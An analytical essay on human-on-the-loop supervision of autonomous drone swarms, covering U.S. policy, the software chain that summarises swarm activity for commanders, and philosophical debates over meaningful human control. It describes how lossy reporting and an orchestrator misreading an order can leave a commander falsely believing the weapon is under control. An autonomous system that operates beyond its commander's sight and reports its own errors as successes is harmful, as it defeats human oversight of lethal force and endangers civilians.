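# Human-on-the-loop supervision of autonomous weapons and dependence on what the system reports

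## What on-the-loop supervision is and how a swarm reports to its commander

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a person watches an autonomous weapon system and can step in to stop it. Once activated, the system identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces adopted this kind of supervision for defence against missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. Several are now building swarms, in which many unmanned vehicles share information and divide tasks among themselves under one human command. No commander can watch a hundred drones directly, so the commander watches a summary that the swarm's own software produces, in the form of a map, a dashboard or a few lines of text.

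A commander in this position has formal command, which is the authority and the means to order an attack, stop it and answer for it. But a commander can have full formal command of a swarm and still understand very little of what it is doing. Understanding means knowing what the system is doing and why, well enough to predict its behavior and notice when its report is wrong. Some writers on these weapons consider formal command enough for human control. Others, who argue for "meaningful human control", want understanding as well, and some doubt that anyone supervising a swarm can have real control at all.

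### In, on and off the loop

The loop is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop watches and can stop attacks, which otherwise go ahead. When humans are off the loop, nobody can intervene after launch.

The U.S. Department of Defense uses different terms. Its policy directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that "human" had been dropped. The change probably matters little, since the new glossary defines an operator as a person. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one whose operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous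 weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones.

The match is rough. An operator who selects one formation of tanks makes a single choice that may cover a dozen attacks, so a weapon can be semi-autonomous in the American sense without anyone approving each strike. An operator-supervised weapon is still an autonomous weapon under the directive, even though its operator can stop it. American policy also does not require a human in the loop. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) treats that requirement as a myth that Pentagon officials and think tanks keep citing. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use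 of force". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that they had deliberately kept the phrase vague because the right level varies with the environment.

Hardware alone does not determine whether a drone's operator is in the loop or on it. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and Just Security describes them as able to run a whole mission cycle unaided. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. An outsider could not tell from inspecting the drone which arrangement its owners use, and the owners could switch between the two by changing their policy.

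### From missile defence to swarms

A ship or base under attack by several missiles at once may have only seconds to deal with each, less than a person needs to look at a radar track, judge it and approve a shot. Under on-the-loop supervision, the crew therefore decides in advance to switch the weapon on when an attack threatens and let it engage any target that fits the profile, but can still shut it off.

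U.S. policy normally requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense waives this review for operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that the weapons target equipment, not people. The same exemption covers the defence of unmanned vehicles already on operations.

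Supervision is comparatively easy in that setting. The operator is in or near whatever is under attack and may have other ways of knowing what is coming. The weapon guards one place and fires at a narrow class of targets, and few civilian objects move like an incoming missile.

An attacking swarm lacks most of the conditions that make it easier for a crew to supervise a gun beside them. The swarm flies away from its operator, and it may look for trucks, which civilians also drive. The search can last most of an hour. The drones reassign tasks among themselves as they go, so one that was scouting at the last update may be attacking now. Radio links also drop out. The commander can therefore veto an attack only if they know it is coming and the order to stop arrives, both of which a crew beside its own gun can largely take for granted.

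Target movement can also make it unclear whether a weapon is semi-autonomous. An article in Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. At launch, the swarm appears semi-autonomous because a person chose a specific group of targets. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is selecting the targets itself, and the original human judgment may no longer cover what it hits. The directive excludes a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, from the meaning of "specific target group", but it contains no rule for a group that disperses while the drones are on their way.

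### An illustrative mission

In a hypothetical mission, with round figures that describe no real system, a commander sends 100 drones over a district for 40 minutes with orders to find and destroy enemy vehicles. In that time the swarm's software classifies 300 objects. It nominates 60 of them as targets and strikes each one unless the commander vetoes it. The software has classified 54 of the 60 correctly and six incorrectly. The commander does not know how many were misclassified or which ones.

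If the nominations came evenly spaced, there would be 40 seconds for each and no time for anything else. It is not specified whether the software also made mistakes among the 240 objects it passed over.

In American terms this is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, because the commander named a type of target and the software picked the individual targets. It attacks instead of defending, so the exemption for missile defence does not apply. The three senior officials would have to approve it, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense granted a waiver for urgent military need.

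### The reporting chain

The software between commander and swarm, which the Pentagon calls an orchestrator, turns the commander's orders into tasks for the machines and the machines' data into reports for the commander. Reporting takes roughly six steps, though real systems will merge or reorder some of them. Suppose one of the six misclassified objects is a farm lorry under a tarpaulin, parked by a treeline. Its scores below are invented too.

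A swarm's report to its commander starts with sensor data. A drone's camera records only what is in its field of view as the drone passes, at the camera's resolution and in its part of the spectrum. It would miss, for example, a driver unloading sacks of feed ten minutes before the drone arrived.

Next, a vision model on board the drone classifies the picture. The model is a neural network trained on labelled images, and it outputs a label and a score, such as "military truck, 0.71". The score is not necessarily the probability that the label is correct. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes models of this kind that recognise weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds. This step discards the picture or leaves it on the drone, and it usually discards the runner-up label too ("civilian lorry, 0.24"). Designers have a strong reason to accept this loss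 because radio capacity is limited. If each compressed video feed takes two megabits per second, a hundred drones would need 200 megabits per second, while a label with a position and a time fits in about a hundred bytes.

Three drones have seen the lorry. In a step called fusion, software has to work out that their three detections are one object and combine them into a single track. The Pentagon wants its own orchestrator to fuse data so that it can coordinate across the entire fleet, NextGen Defense reports. One drone labelled the lorry as civilian, but the track shows only the label the other two gave it. The track also leaves out that those two drones ran the same model on much the same view, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

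Then the software selects what to show, using rules and thresholds that somebody usually sets before the mission. In the example, it puts 60 objects in front of the commander and keeps 240 in the background. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir claims that its MetaConstellation platform, which combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors, automatically notifies users when conditions they have defined are met. The lorry goes on the list with a threshold of 0.65, but would have stayed off with one of 0.75. The commander sees neither the threshold nor how close the lorry came to it. The software also leaves out most of what the drones themselves are doing, including their routes and changes of role.

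The summary turns the selected tracks into symbols or sentences. The lorry becomes a red triangle, or a line such as "Truck, treeline north of road, high confidence, strike in 35 seconds", in which the word "high" replaces a numerical confidence score. Wood and colleagues note that vendors advertise large language models for writing concise briefings from changing data. A written briefing can influence its reader in ways that a map symbol does not.

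The last filter is the commander's own attention. Items that the commander does not open have no effect on any decision, however accurate they are.

Information lost early in this chain cannot be recovered later. A plain-language query tool of the sort Palantir advertises lets a user ask for clarification, but the answer can draw only on what earlier steps have kept. Designers can store the images, attach a thumbnail to each nomination or display the dissenting label. Each of these uses bandwidth or takes time, and the commander has 40 seconds per target.

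### Epistemic dependence

*Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher Hardwig (1985), analyses a milder form of the commander's position. Hardwig notes that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer or that his car stalls because of its carburettor. In such cases, one person, B, lacks evidence for a claim *p* but has good reason to think that another person, A, has it. Suppose B is the commander, A is the source of the report, and *p* is the claim that the object by the treeline is a military truck. B's reasons are about A, and Hardwig argues that they are not evidence for *p*, because the case for *p* is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence than it was before. The chain of trust must also end with someone who has the evidence itself.

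Hardwig thinks that believing in this way is rational, and often more rational than thinking for oneself. A layman who insisted on checking everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. His extreme case is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was reached. He concludes that either a person can know such a result "vicariously" or only the group knows it. Dependence is therefore not a defect in itself. Long before there were drones, generals who had never seen the front knew it through other people's reports.

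But this kind of deference depends on B being able to learn something about A. B can find out whether A has done the sustained work that makes someone an expert, and can ask another expert, C, how good A is. Hardwig concedes that asking C only extends and refines B's reliance on experts. B may also have grounds to refuse to defer if A has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such grounds matter more to laymen than to fellow experts, who can test A's argument directly. If B cannot find out who the experts are, "rational deference becomes impossible".

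Some of this carries over to a swarm. Test records can give the commander good reason to think the classifier is reliable, at least in conditions like those of the tests. In the example, the commander might know that nine nominations in ten are right, but that is an average and applies equally to the lorry and the 54 real targets. To tell them apart, the commander needs a C. Another drone with the same camera and model is a poor one because it is likely to make the same mistake. If the drone has already overwritten the image, the chain may not end in evidence either.

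In the study of these weapons, the term "epistemic dependence" is best reserved for having no way to know something except through a source one cannot check. This is narrower than trusting an expert, since someone who trusts an expert may have ways to check but not use them. An independent channel, meaning a source of information about the swarm's conduct that shares none of its sensors, software or training, would end the dependence for whatever it covers. For example, a scout with binoculars would end it for one treeline.

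The analogy with experts is weak in one respect. Hardwig's A can give reasons when questioned, but there is no obvious answer when a commander asks a classifier, "Why do you think that is a truck?" The classifier does have a track record, which may be all the commander needs to decide how far to trust it in general.

### What armed forces have fielded, tested and announced

The best publicly documented weapons in use tend either to keep a human in the loop or to leave the human out. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final targets on their screens. According to Just Security, the quadcopters' onboard software could adjust course after losing the signal and identify and prioritise targets by computer vision. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that appeared in February 2025, can reportedly complete an attack with no operator,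 a description that traces back to Ukrainian intelligence. Neither example involves one person supervising a swarm. An estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to drones, but it covers drones of every kind and doesn't measure swarming.

China has demonstrated larger swarms. On 25 March 2026 state television broadcast a test of Atlas, a system in which one operator in a command vehicle manages up to 96 drones. Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026) says each launcher carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds. The swarm supposedly identified the command vehicle among three similar-looking targets on its own. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* warns that these claims come from state media and affiliated experts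 and have not been independently verified. Neither account says whether the operator approves strikes, can veto them or only launches the drones. In January the same broadcaster had claimed a test with more than 200 drones under a single soldier, and NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator* mentions footage of researchers following the drones' live status on a screen. In September the state-owned maker of Atlas, describing its own market, wrote that China was moving from small demonstrations to "systematic deployment" (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*).

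A far smaller American test on 8 January 2026, called Swarm Forge, used one leader drone and three expendable attackers against three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader "will identify what needs to be hit". But Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) reports that, according to Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. If Auterion is right, the test was not on-the-loop supervision.

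The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is the American project that bears most directly on the reporting chain. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, launched it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group on 13 January 2026 as a contest with up to $100 million in prizes. Entrants had to build software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet of air, ground and sea vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Warfare Group, said in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) that the human must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". The buyers also foresaw that a display could make commanders believe they have more control than they do. Their guidance for companies, quoted by Breaking Defense,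 requires software that works when links come and go and shows operators realistically what communications they have and what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

The Pentagon announced on 19 November 2026 that the programme had advanced and promised to publish the results once the challenge is complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The contest was supposed to last six months. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators ran live tests and assessed whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles. The announcement also lists helping operators "understand" their systems as one of the aims. A display that hides more information can reduce the operator's workload but also their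 understanding, and no results on either have been made public yet.

Language models have been proposed for translating a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a swarm. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, found OpenAI's logo on at least two successful entries. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI's model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm or in targeting. However, a graphic in one entry places OpenAI's software between the human and the machines, in a box labelled "Orchestrator". Some defence officials worried about generative models going beyond translation. Later phases of the contest extend to "target-related awareness and sharing" and then to "launch to termination". The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for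 voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that SpaceX and xAI, which merged in early 2026, are working across the entire project. All of this reporting concerns orders sent to the swarm. Given what vendors advertise, it is reasonable to guess that a language model will also write the swarm's reports to its commander, but this has not yet been documented.

NODA AI, one of the firms named in that entry, has since claimed a much bigger role. In August it announced a $100 million Pentagon contract for orchestration software that lets missions continue "in accordance with the commander's intent" when communications degrade (NODA AI, 2026). The press release does not mention the challenge. The company presents as a selling point the situation in which the commander can neither see what the swarm is doing nor stop it.

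Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026, with a target date of 1 October 2027 and an interim team called Project Agincourt. The command "remains a concept," according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president could set it up under existing law, but its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation and its budget powers may need legislation. In a letter of 19 October, the two men who lead Agincourt promise that evidence from exercises and combat will determine which systems grow, but they give no date for the start of operational testing, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

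A U.S. Department of Defense directive already requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. On a narrow reading, a screen could meet the feedback requirement by showing that all 100 drones are working and on task, even if six targets on the list were wrong. A broader clause calls for data sources that relevant personnel can audit, and another requires monitoring after fielding. Monitoring seems uneven in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was deployed.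 The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The directive may change, because a White House memorandum in 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days. No new text seems to have appeared by early December.

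## The view that human command is enough

Supporters of this view hold that a commander can control a weapon without watching it. They say control lies in the decisions people make before and around an attack: which weapon to use, how thoroughly to test it, what it may attack, where and for how long, and who is accountable for the result. A gunner cannot call back a long-range shell, but people still regard the gun as under control. On this view, the commander of the 100 drones likewise made the important decisions by choosing the district, the 40 minutes and the type of target.

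If this view is right, dependence on what the system reports matters much less than it first appears. Even if a misleading summary undermines the commander's veto, it doesn't change the limits they set before launch.

### What American policy requires and leaves open

American policy turns much of this view into rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the armed services to design weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This duty covers the weapon's design and related training and doctrine, so it does not mandate a human in the loop.

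The rules require tests to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", an obvious worry with a swarm. Lawyers review each weapon. If changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings, or to the enemy's likely countermeasures, take it outside the original approval, it must go through senior review again. A swarm that officials approved for hunting tanks in a desert would probably need a new review before hunting trucks in farmland.

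A weapon that cannot keep to its commander's intentions must break off or ask the operator. This rule works for limits that a drone can measure, such as the edge of its area. It does not protect a farm lorry that the software has mislabelled as a military truck, because the strike appears to be what the commander ordered.

The directive does require commanders to understand the system, but only in general terms. Training and doctrine must help them understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions. A commander could meet that standard by knowing that the classifier confuses lorries with army trucks, and still not know that it is doing so now.

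The main gap is the word "appropriate", which the 2023 revision, like the original, did not clarify, according to the Arms Control Association. The directive also sets no limit on how many drones one person may supervise and no minimum time for a decision. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the policy at the Pentagon, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover early research and field experiments, Breaking Defense reported. Just Security points out that it is also unclear where the directive would place AI agents that combine data and propose actions to commanders. A swarm's own orchestrator presumably counts as part of the weapon, but a separate command platform that summarises reports from many units might not.

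Allies have chosen similarly flexible wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's principles. Because these terms are flexible, an outsider cannot say whether 40 seconds per target meets the standard.

### Whether the directive has changed

The 2023 directive still appears to be in force in early December 2026, although this is hard to confirm. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, so its deadline for an update passed on 3 September. The memorandum also orders annual reviews.

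The Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. In the doctrine, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is close to on-the-loop supervision. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine is about future systems and the official was describing current ones.

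The June memorandum gives some hints about the coming text. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action. This goes beyond the feedback on status that the directive requires, but the definition does not specify where the information about outcomes should come from. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, discuss how the memorandum places accountability for AI inside the military chain of command and not with outside regulators, which fits the view that command is enough.

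Congress may settle part of this by law. Xiaodon Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and spell out part of its meaning. Systems would have to allow human supervision and intervention, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Read literally, this would rule out weapons that nobody can stop after launch, which the directive permits once the senior officials have agreed. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. As of 17 November, Congress had yet to negotiate a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

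### Judgment spread over a weapon's life

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that people in this debate look for human control too late in the process. She imagines a Reaper drone that spots enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires, killing six noncombatants. The public then argues about whether the operator had meaningful human control. Trabucco thinks this is the wrong question, because a campaign planner had already authorised such strikes in remote areas and somebody had designed the drone to fire if the operator did not answer in time.

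Trabucco also doubts that meaningful human control is a distinct standard. The British group Article 36, which introduced the phrase in 2013, asked for adequate information about the attack, a positive human action to start it, and accountability for its outcome. She answers that the law of armed conflict already requires the information. She also argues that requiring a positive action gives up the speed that armed forces want from autonomy, and that accountability has no effect on how the weapon behaves because it arises after the attack.

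Some of these answers are stronger than others. Article 36's list includes information on why a specific object has been suggested as a target. Trabucco's discussion mentions geography, intelligence about the target and the weapon's effects, but omits that item, which the commander lacks in the case of the lorry. Her point about positive action identifies a drawback, and she accepts that a human who authorises each strike does have meaningful control. Her point about accountability is a problem for the view that command is enough, because that view relies partly on the commander answering for the result. The best response is probably that commanders who expect to answer for an attack set its limits more carefully. That would change what the commander does, but the classifier would still make the same mistakes.

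Trabucco argues in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* that developers embed their judgment in a weapon when they choose its training data and design its display. Commanders do so when they decide whether to deploy it, against what, and within which limits. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and end attacks that go wrong. Trabucco thinks operators have the least control in some ways, because they get tired or overloaded and the machine may be too fast for them. The limits a commander sets can matter more than a last-minute intervention. In her view, commanders need to understand the risks thoroughly, but they do not need to understand the code, any more than they need to understand the physics of bombs, because experts can explain what matters.

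In the example, engineers picked the pictures of trucks, a staff officer set the threshold at 0.65, and the commander chose the district. All three judgments affected the lorry, but nobody assessed the lorry itself. That alone does not make the arrangement unacceptable, since the crew of a long-range gun does not assess each person near the impact either. The judgments also have to fit together, which is the more serious difficulty. An engineer who trained the classifier on pictures of highways may not know that a commander will use it over farms, and the commander may not know what pictures it was trained on. Trabucco proposes that states specify who exercises judgment, when and where, and involve lawyers from the design stage.

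Her conclusions are too cautious to fully support this view. She writes in the West Point article that supervision alone is unlikely to amount to meaningful control, especially when one operator monitors a swarm. She also declines to claim that all the stages together amount to meaningful control.

### Weapons that nobody can recall

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, defends the stronger claim that even an off-the-loop weapon can be under meaningful human control. If people must control every individual attack, he argues, armed forces must give up missile defences that react faster than any person, and arguably also munitions that scatter several warheads over an area. Wood calls such a standard a "ban in disguise". He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules a weapon will follow,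 and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that control over the policy loop is what counts.

His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are indoors and enemy tanks are still in the field. This removes most of the things the weapon could hit by mistake, without improving its ability to tell them apart from tanks.

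Invented figures can illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose that 120 of the 300 objects in the drone mission were civilian vehicles and that the software mistook six of them, or 5%, for military ones. It also nominated 54 real targets, so 10% of its 60 nominations were wrong. At night, with only 12 civilian vehicles outside, the same software would nominate 0.6 of them on average, and about 1% of the list would be wrong. On a market day with 360 civilian vehicles, it would nominate 18, and 25% of the list would be wrong. The commander can therefore change the share of wrong targets more than twentyfold by choosing when the mission takes place, without looking at a screen.

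The calculation depends on the number of civilian vehicles outside, which the commander can learn from patrols or people who know the district. It also depends on the 5% error rate, which comes from tests and may not hold at night if the drones switch to infrared cameras.

Wood attaches three conditions to his view: armed forces act in good faith, the weapon does not go on learning during the mission, and its users keep it within narrow limits of place and time. He also accepts that an operator who can intervene does not have meaningful control without understanding the machine and the situation, so for Wood, too, formal command is not quite enough. He wants people to understand both before launch, in which case the weapon is what he calls "will-extending" rather than "will-offloading".

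One of Wood's analogies shows where his argument is vulnerable. He sets his office thermostat to 72°F and it runs the heating without him. He would be negligent but still in control if he could change it only in the morning and forgot that a colleague with a medical condition was coming. That seems right for one day. However, people in an office can feel the cold and see a colleague shivering, so they can correct the setting the next day without relying on a report from the thermostat. A commander whose only account of last night's mission comes from the swarm will read that it destroyed 60 military vehicles, whether the true number was 59 or 45. Limits set in advance are only as reliable as the error rate they are based on, and somebody has to keep checking that rate after testing ends.

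### Commanders and their subordinates

Defenders of the swarm's summary can point out that commanders have always depended on reports. A general in the First World War sat miles behind the line and followed the fighting through telephone calls, runners and marked-up maps. He did not choose individual targets either, since a company ordered to clear a wood decided for itself whom to shoot. Historians call some of these generals bad commanders but do not deny that they were in command. If a general could delegate targets, trust reports and still be in control, a critic has to explain why a machine makes the difference.

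In some respects, a machine is a better source of reports than a human subordinate. It reports an exact position within seconds, without the incentive a soldier may have to exaggerate for recognition. Testers can also measure its error rate on thousands of images, a test that junior officers do not undergo.

The critic first replies that a general who doubts a report can ask the lieutenant how he knows, whether he saw guns, and what else the truck might be. The lieutenant may remember something he left out, or admit that he was guessing. A commander who questions a swarm can get only answers based on the data it has kept. But the swarm can send a drone back for another look faster than any patrol, so the commander loses less than it might seem, provided the second look differs from the first.

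Relying on drones' reports may not be comparable to relying on soldiers' reports, because drones running one model are more likely to make the same mistake. Suppose that each of three observers has a 10% chance of mistaking a farm lorry for a military truck. If their errors are independent, all three will make the mistake together 0.1% of the time. If half of each observer's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same gap in training, that rises fiftyfold to about 5%. Soldiers share causes of error too, including rumours and bad briefings, but a general also hears from the artillery, the neighbouring division and the medics, who did not all learn to recognise trucks from the same pictures.

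Shared concepts also matter. A lieutenant ordered to destroy enemy vehicles knows what the order is for, and would wonder whether to attack a truck full of animal feed. His mistakes tend to be ones the general could imagine making. A classifier has only learned which images resemble those that people labelled "military truck", and it can fail on a tarpaulin or a shadow for reasons that would not occur to anyone. Commanders can learn about these failures from testing, as Wood's commander learned about bulldozers, but only the ones that testers found.

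Punishment is the least clear of the four differences. A court martial can jail an officer who invents a report, and that threat encourages both honesty and cover-ups. A classifier does not hide errors to avoid punishment, but the company that built it has a contract to protect. The risk of losing that contract years later is a weak incentive to report tonight's errors accurately. The commander may be the only person left to blame for the lorry, which is a question for the law on command responsibility.

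Much of the analogy still holds. It shows that commanders can delegate the choice of targets and act on unverified reports, and that neither practice alone means they have lost control. It also works fairly well for averages established by testing. It breaks down when one software system produces every report, because then no report can contradict another. If an orchestrator wrongly interprets "enemy vehicles" to include tractors, it will send drones to attack tractors and then report each burning tractor as a success. Because the order to the drones and the report contain the same mistake, the mission appears to have gone to plan.

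A supervisor who relies entirely on the system's reports is like a general who receives every message through a single staff officer, who also writes all the general's orders. Armies have long avoided that arrangement by sending liaison officers and inspectors to see for themselves. A missile-defence crew can look at the sky over their own ship, so most of the analogy with ordinary military command holds for them. For the commander of a distant swarm, it holds only to the extent that a patrol, a satellite or another outside source can report on the area where the swarm operates.

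## The view that control requires understanding

Advocates of meaningful human control think that formal command is not enough, because a person can have it without knowing what they are ordering. They mostly accept that limits on place, time and targets matter. Their disagreement with people who think command is enough is about how much the commander has to know, before launch and while the drones are in the air.

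### What the human has to know

Horowitz and Scharre report in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) that Article 36's 2013 list covers why an object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. Article 36 wanted control over each attack. It allowed that one attack may include several objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a person's timely attention.

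Another campaigning group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, went further in 2014 and asked for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. If no war has ever met this standard, we can't learn much from it about what autonomy changes.

Their own standard is lower. The human needs enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful, and must make a conscious decision on that basis. Armed forces must also test the weapon and train its operators. No one person needs all the information, since people in a chain of command can rely on each other's decisions, though not blindly.

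Two cases illustrate the standard. In the first, a person sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. A human fires every shot, but control is "far from meaningful". In the second, a fighter pilot launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot has only seconds to decide and relies on sensors and computers for every reading, but Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot does have meaningful control.

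The pilot is a difficult case for anyone who thinks that dependence on machines rules out control. On their account, the pilot has control because of training in how the weapon behaves and where it fails, and because of other knowledge of the situation to check the readings against. The commander of the 100 drones could have the same training but, with one line of text and 40 seconds per target, may have little else to check the text against.

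In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a paper for diplomats in Geneva, Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes write that a user should understand three things: which outcomes to seek and avoid, the technology, and the context in which it will work. The technology should be predictable, reliable and open to questions about its goals and reasoning. A person must start the process while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and some person or system must be able to intervene in time. Roff and Moyes also observe that confidence in information depends on things like closeness to the source, the source's past record and whether anyone can verify the information. A commander whose source is the swarm can rely on at most one of these, its past record.

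Roff and Moyes also put the duty at the tactical level, where someone decides on a particular attack. A general's broad orders would not satisfy it, and a weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a human order. The duty therefore depends on how much counts as one attack, which they concede nobody has defined in practical terms. The commander's judgment at launch covers the whole 40-minute mission if it is one attack, but 60 attacks would require 60 judgments. They expect autonomy to push armed forces to define an attack more broadly, which would leave commanders with less and less information about any one target.

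About a decade after Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control", Roff complained that almost everyone had misread it. In *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, she insists that it meant processes and rules that people create and enforce, not a person firing every shot. Nobody has ever had absolute physical control of a weapon after releasing it, from the sling to the nuclear missile, and she thinks it is illogical, and can be inhumane, to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon because a human fired the mortar. She also argues that the American phrase "appropriate human judgment" means essentially the same thing as meaningful human control.

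This correction narrows the gap with Trabucco and Wood, who also look for control in decisions made before the weapon fires. But it concerns whether a person fires the weapon, while the 2016 demands mostly concern what people know. A commander who leaves the firing to the machine may still need to understand the purpose of the attack, how the machine works and the place where it will be used.

### Tracking and tracing

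The fullest philosophical account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees good reason to run outside and help a stranger, but cannot, fails the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

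Tracking means that the whole system, people and interfaces included, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. For the facts they borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Applied to the swarm, it has two parts:

- If the object were a military truck, the software would label it as one.
- If the object were not a military truck, the software would not label it as one.

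The "would" covers situations that did not arise on the day, which makes the test harder to pass than an ordinary accuracy test. Suppose, as before, that 120 of the 300 objects are civilian vehicles and the software mistakes six of them for military ones, so it gets 95% of them right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that software with some error rate can track, and leave people to set a reasonable threshold. But they also describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well but turned out to be relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. The swarm's classifier might similarly have learned to treat a tarpaulin as the sign of a military vehicle. If only six of the 120 civilian vehicles had a tarpaulin that day, it would still have scored 95%. On a wet day, with tarpaulins on 60 of them, the same software could nominate all 60, more than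 the 54 real targets.

This is a problem for Wood's argument that a commander can control a weapon by choosing when and where to use it. His method works if the commander knows what the errors depend on. A commander who believes they depend on the number of civilian vehicles, when they depend on the weather, will choose the wrong time to use the weapon.

The system must also respond to the reasons for its use. The commander wants the enemy's vehicles destroyed because they are supporting an assault. If the enemy unit surrenders after 20 minutes, that reason no longer applies, and a swarm that responded to it would stop or ask for instructions. The swarm in the example continues unless the commander hears of the surrender and calls off the drones, because a surrender does not change what a truck looks like from above.

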